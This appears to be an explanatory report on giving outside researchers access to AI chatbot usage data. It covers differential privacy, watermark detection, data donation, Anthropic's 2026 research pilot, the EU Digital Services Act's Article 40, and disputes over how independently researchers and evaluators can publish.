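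The noise is about 1.4 for a single count in which each person appears at most once. If a company publishes a topic's count every week for a year, and one person can appear in every count, k is 52 and the noise rises to about 74. That is about 1% of a weekly count of 6,000, but larger than a weekly count of 50. A company could therefore publish fairly accurate weekly figures for common topics in large regions, but not for rare topics in small towns.

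The same approach can protect summaries of conversations. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a Google system that groups conversations and extracts keywords under this protection before a language model writes the summaries. *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use* (Pravilov, 2026) compares that system with one modelled on Clio, the earlier version of Anthropic Insights, which has no such mathematical guarantee.

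### Checking whether a model wrote a text

An AI company could tell researchers whether one of its models wrote a text, either by testing for a watermark or by searching its logs. Researchers could then estimate how much of the text in local newspapers, for example, came from that company's models. This would also show what happens to a text after it leaves the chat, which is the largest gap in ordinary logs. A log search would work only while the company kept the logs, and could miss heavily edited text.

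The check could also expose individuals. An employer could submit a worker's report to find out whether the worker had used AI. Accepting only batches of 1,000 texts and returning only the number of matches would not prevent this, because the employer could submit a batch with and without the report and see whether the number changed. Adding noise to each answer and limiting how often people can ask would hide that difference while hardly affecting an estimate of 200 matches in 1,000.

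In May 2025, Google announced a tool for checking its SynthID watermark and invited journalists and researchers to join a waiting list. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, had recommended that social media platforms share such signals with researchers, along with a measure of how certain each signal is. Nicholas would restrict this to vetted researchers, since people with unlimited access could learn how to evade the detector.

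### Exports that record exposure

Of the five major chatbots Nicholas reviewed in 2024, only ChatGPT let users download their conversations. Users can donate such exports to researchers, but the exports record almost only personal exposure. A search engine could add an entry to a user's export for each AI summary it showed them, and a social network could mark the posts it believes are AI-generated. Researchers could then estimate how unevenly AI content is distributed among people.

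Making exports easier would also improve the sample. *Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, reports that fewer people take part in research when they have to install a plug-in or download their YouTube history than when they only have to provide a Twitter handle. The center therefore asks AI companies to build data donation into their products.

Because people choose to donate, the privacy risk to them is lower than if a company shared their data without asking. The center also argues that chats avoid a problem with social media feeds, which contain posts by people who never agreed to take part. But chats can contain other people's information too, such as a colleague's email or details of a friend's illness.

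### Linking logs to surveys

With users' consent, a company could link its logs to survey answers or health records. Researchers could then study whether people who received a different version of a chatbot became lonelier or saw a doctor sooner. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, argues that researchers need to follow the same anonymous users over many sessions, because some patterns take months to develop. It cites the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024, later confided in it, and died by suicide in April 2025. The public knows how those conversations developed only because his family sued OpenAI. The center advised the family's lawyers.

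Meta's studies of the 2020 American election show that such links are possible at large scale. Meta's staff and outside academics recruited consenting Facebook and Instagram users, changed what some of them saw, and linked records of their activity to their survey answers. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of in the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly.

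However, Meta had also changed the comparison group's ordinary feed. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that emergency measures around the election had reduced the amount of unreliable news in it. The experiment still compares the two feeds as they were that autumn, but the ordinary feed might have looked worse in a normal month. An AI company could cause the same problem by updating its model during a study, so researchers need a dated list of changes for the comparison group too.

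Linked records carry the highest privacy risk, because a person's age, town and job may be enough to identify them and connect them to everything in their chats. The Center for Humane Technology suggests learning from medicine. UK Biobank lets approved researchers study half a million volunteers. The American drug regulator's Sentinel System sends researchers' queries to hospitals and insurers, which return only the answers. The center describes existing partnerships with AI companies as one-off and time-limited.

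### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic's 2026 pilot is the most detailed public example of an AI company opening its usage data to outsiders. Anthropic believes the pilot produced the first public, independent studies of such data by outside researchers. In February, the company started working with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which it selected partly because it already knew and trusted them. Each group chose its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers.

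The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds:

- the privacy of users
- information that could help people break its usage rules
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

Anthropic paid for the analyses, read the draft papers and asked for corrections to descriptions of the method. Otherwise the company had no say over the findings, and the researchers could publish results that it found inconvenient.

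Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description. They altered or removed a small share:

| Group | Conversations studied | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely because the question was badly worded. Staff removed clusters describing misuse only if they explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and they told the researchers why. These cuts would hardly affect a study of homework or cooking, but a study of how people get around safeguards could be missing the most relevant descriptions, even if they are a small share of the total.

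Anthropic also tested whether the results could expose anyone by giving them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users or organisations. They could not identify anybody, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. The test is good evidence that a determined outsider could not easily identify users from these results, but weaker evidence about other datasets or an attacker with more time.

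In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This will protect people better, but it will also hide rare problems. If a cluster needed at least 100 users and each user contributed one conversation, a problem would have to appear in at least 100 of 250,000 sampled conversations, or 0.04%, to be visible. A problem that affected 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times, so nobody outside the company would see it.

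### What the pilot could not measure

Anthropic chose a period for METR's sample that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare coding before and after the release. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time. But the sample did not follow the same users across the release, so some of the apparent improvement could come from different people using the new model or from people giving it different tasks. METR could adjust for the type of task, but not for each programmer's usual speed.

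The design also excludes anything that happens after a chat. Because the pilot left out business customers, it covers little of the AI use that reaches patients, shoppers and readers without their knowledge.

The review process made the pilot slow and expensive. Anthropic has not decided how far it can expand the programme. It has published the results that the three groups received. Other researchers can reanalyse these results at no further risk to users, but nobody outside the company can check them against the conversations.

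### A legal right to data in Europe

In 2024, Nicholas knew of no AI company that shared usage data with outside researchers. He proposed three ways to change this: letting users donate their chats, publishing reports on how people use AI in areas such as health and finance, and giving researchers direct access under privacy safeguards. Anthropic's pilot is a version of the third approach, with the company running queries for researchers. Nicholas noted that the EU's Digital Services Act might eventually require chatbot companies to give researchers access.

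Article 40 of that law applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and media pluralism. A national regulator checks each request. Article 40(12) also covers researchers without this vetting, including those at non-profits, but only for publicly accessible data.

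Researchers can already use these rules to study AI Overviews, because the rules cover Google Search. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests in October 2025, after the rules for such requests took effect 20 months late. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read the summary.

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The European Commission classed it as a very large search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

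It is unclear how much of ChatGPT researchers will be allowed to study. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Nicholas raised the possibility that chats might count as private communication and fall outside Article 40. The right to public data will help little, because most chats are not public.

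Article 40 also covers only data that a company already has, so researchers cannot use it to make the company run an experiment. They could request the results of tests the company has already done, which the Commission's 2025 rules on data access list as an example. But if OpenAI updates a model for everyone at once, researchers cannot create a comparison group afterwards by requesting data. Hospitals and shops that build OpenAI's models into their own products probably fall outside the designation as well.

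### Privacy, trade secrets, misuse and cost

The case for keeping data private is strongest for full conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and might stop asking for help if they thought a researcher could read what they wrote. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal showed that outsiders can misuse personal data when a company gives them too much access. The Center for Humane Technology argues that leaving the data solely with AI companies is even riskier, but that argument does not justify releasing conversations when totals would answer the research question.

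Companies have also used privacy as an excuse. In 2021, Facebook shut down the NYU Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the political ads they saw. Facebook said that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, required this, but the commission said it did not.

Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern when companies share conversations. Nicholas cites a team at Berkeley that trained a model on 70,000 conversations shared by ChatGPT users. The training cost about $300, and when the team had GPT-4 grade the answers, the model scored about 90% as high as ChatGPT. Weekly counts of health questions could not be used to train such a model, although a competitor might learn from them which markets are growing.

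The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to withhold some details than to withhold whole topics. Describing a successful way around a safeguard could help others copy it, but a company can report how many people tried without that risk. Anthropic made roughly this distinction in its pilot.

Sharing data takes resources from both researchers and companies. AlgorithmWatch found its election research "challenging and resource-intensive", and the request process was difficult for Microsoft too. A company that shares data may also attract bad publicity that its more secretive competitors avoid. The Center for Humane Technology therefore wants AI companies to build a shared query system, which would also let researchers compare chatbots. The NYU center argues that openness can help companies, because the public otherwise hears mainly from people who deliberately try to make chatbots fail. Lists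 of changes and holdout results would take far fewer resources to provide than a programme like Anthropic's, since companies produce most of this information for their own use.

### Who decides what researchers can publish

Even well-run partnerships leave the company a lot of influence. Michael Wagner, a political scientist and the independent rapporteur for Meta's 2020 project, judged the studies rigorous but did not consider the arrangement a model for future research. The academics had the final say over their papers, and Meta did not pay them, but they depended on Meta's staff to handle the data and to tell them what data existed. Wagner called this "independence by permission", and Marsh sees the same danger in OpenAI's work with researchers at Harvard and Duke.

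A company can shape findings by choosing the researchers or ruling out certain data, even if it never edits the paper. The Center for Humane Technology adds that researchers may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they need the company's goodwill for their next study. Anthropic's contracts protect the right to publish but cannot remove that worry. Its partners chose their own questions, which addresses part of the criticism. Anthropic could address more of it by letting an independent auditor check some of the totals against the conversations.

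In October 2026, a related dispute became public about outside evaluators who assess the safety of AI models, some of them working inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements.

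But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another person told Reuters that what companies regard as secret can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

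According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, which are still getting to know its models, it reserves the right to check and approve reports first. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports, but it normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose any large cuts.

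Evaluators and researchers who study usage need different data, but both depend on how the company defines "confidential". Confidentiality was also one of the four grounds for review in Anthropic's pilot. Nicholas argued in 2024 that companies should not have final approval over research on usage data, and that neutral outsiders should help decide which researchers get access. Article 40 partly addresses this by letting regulators decide who gets access, but companies still decide under voluntary arrangements.
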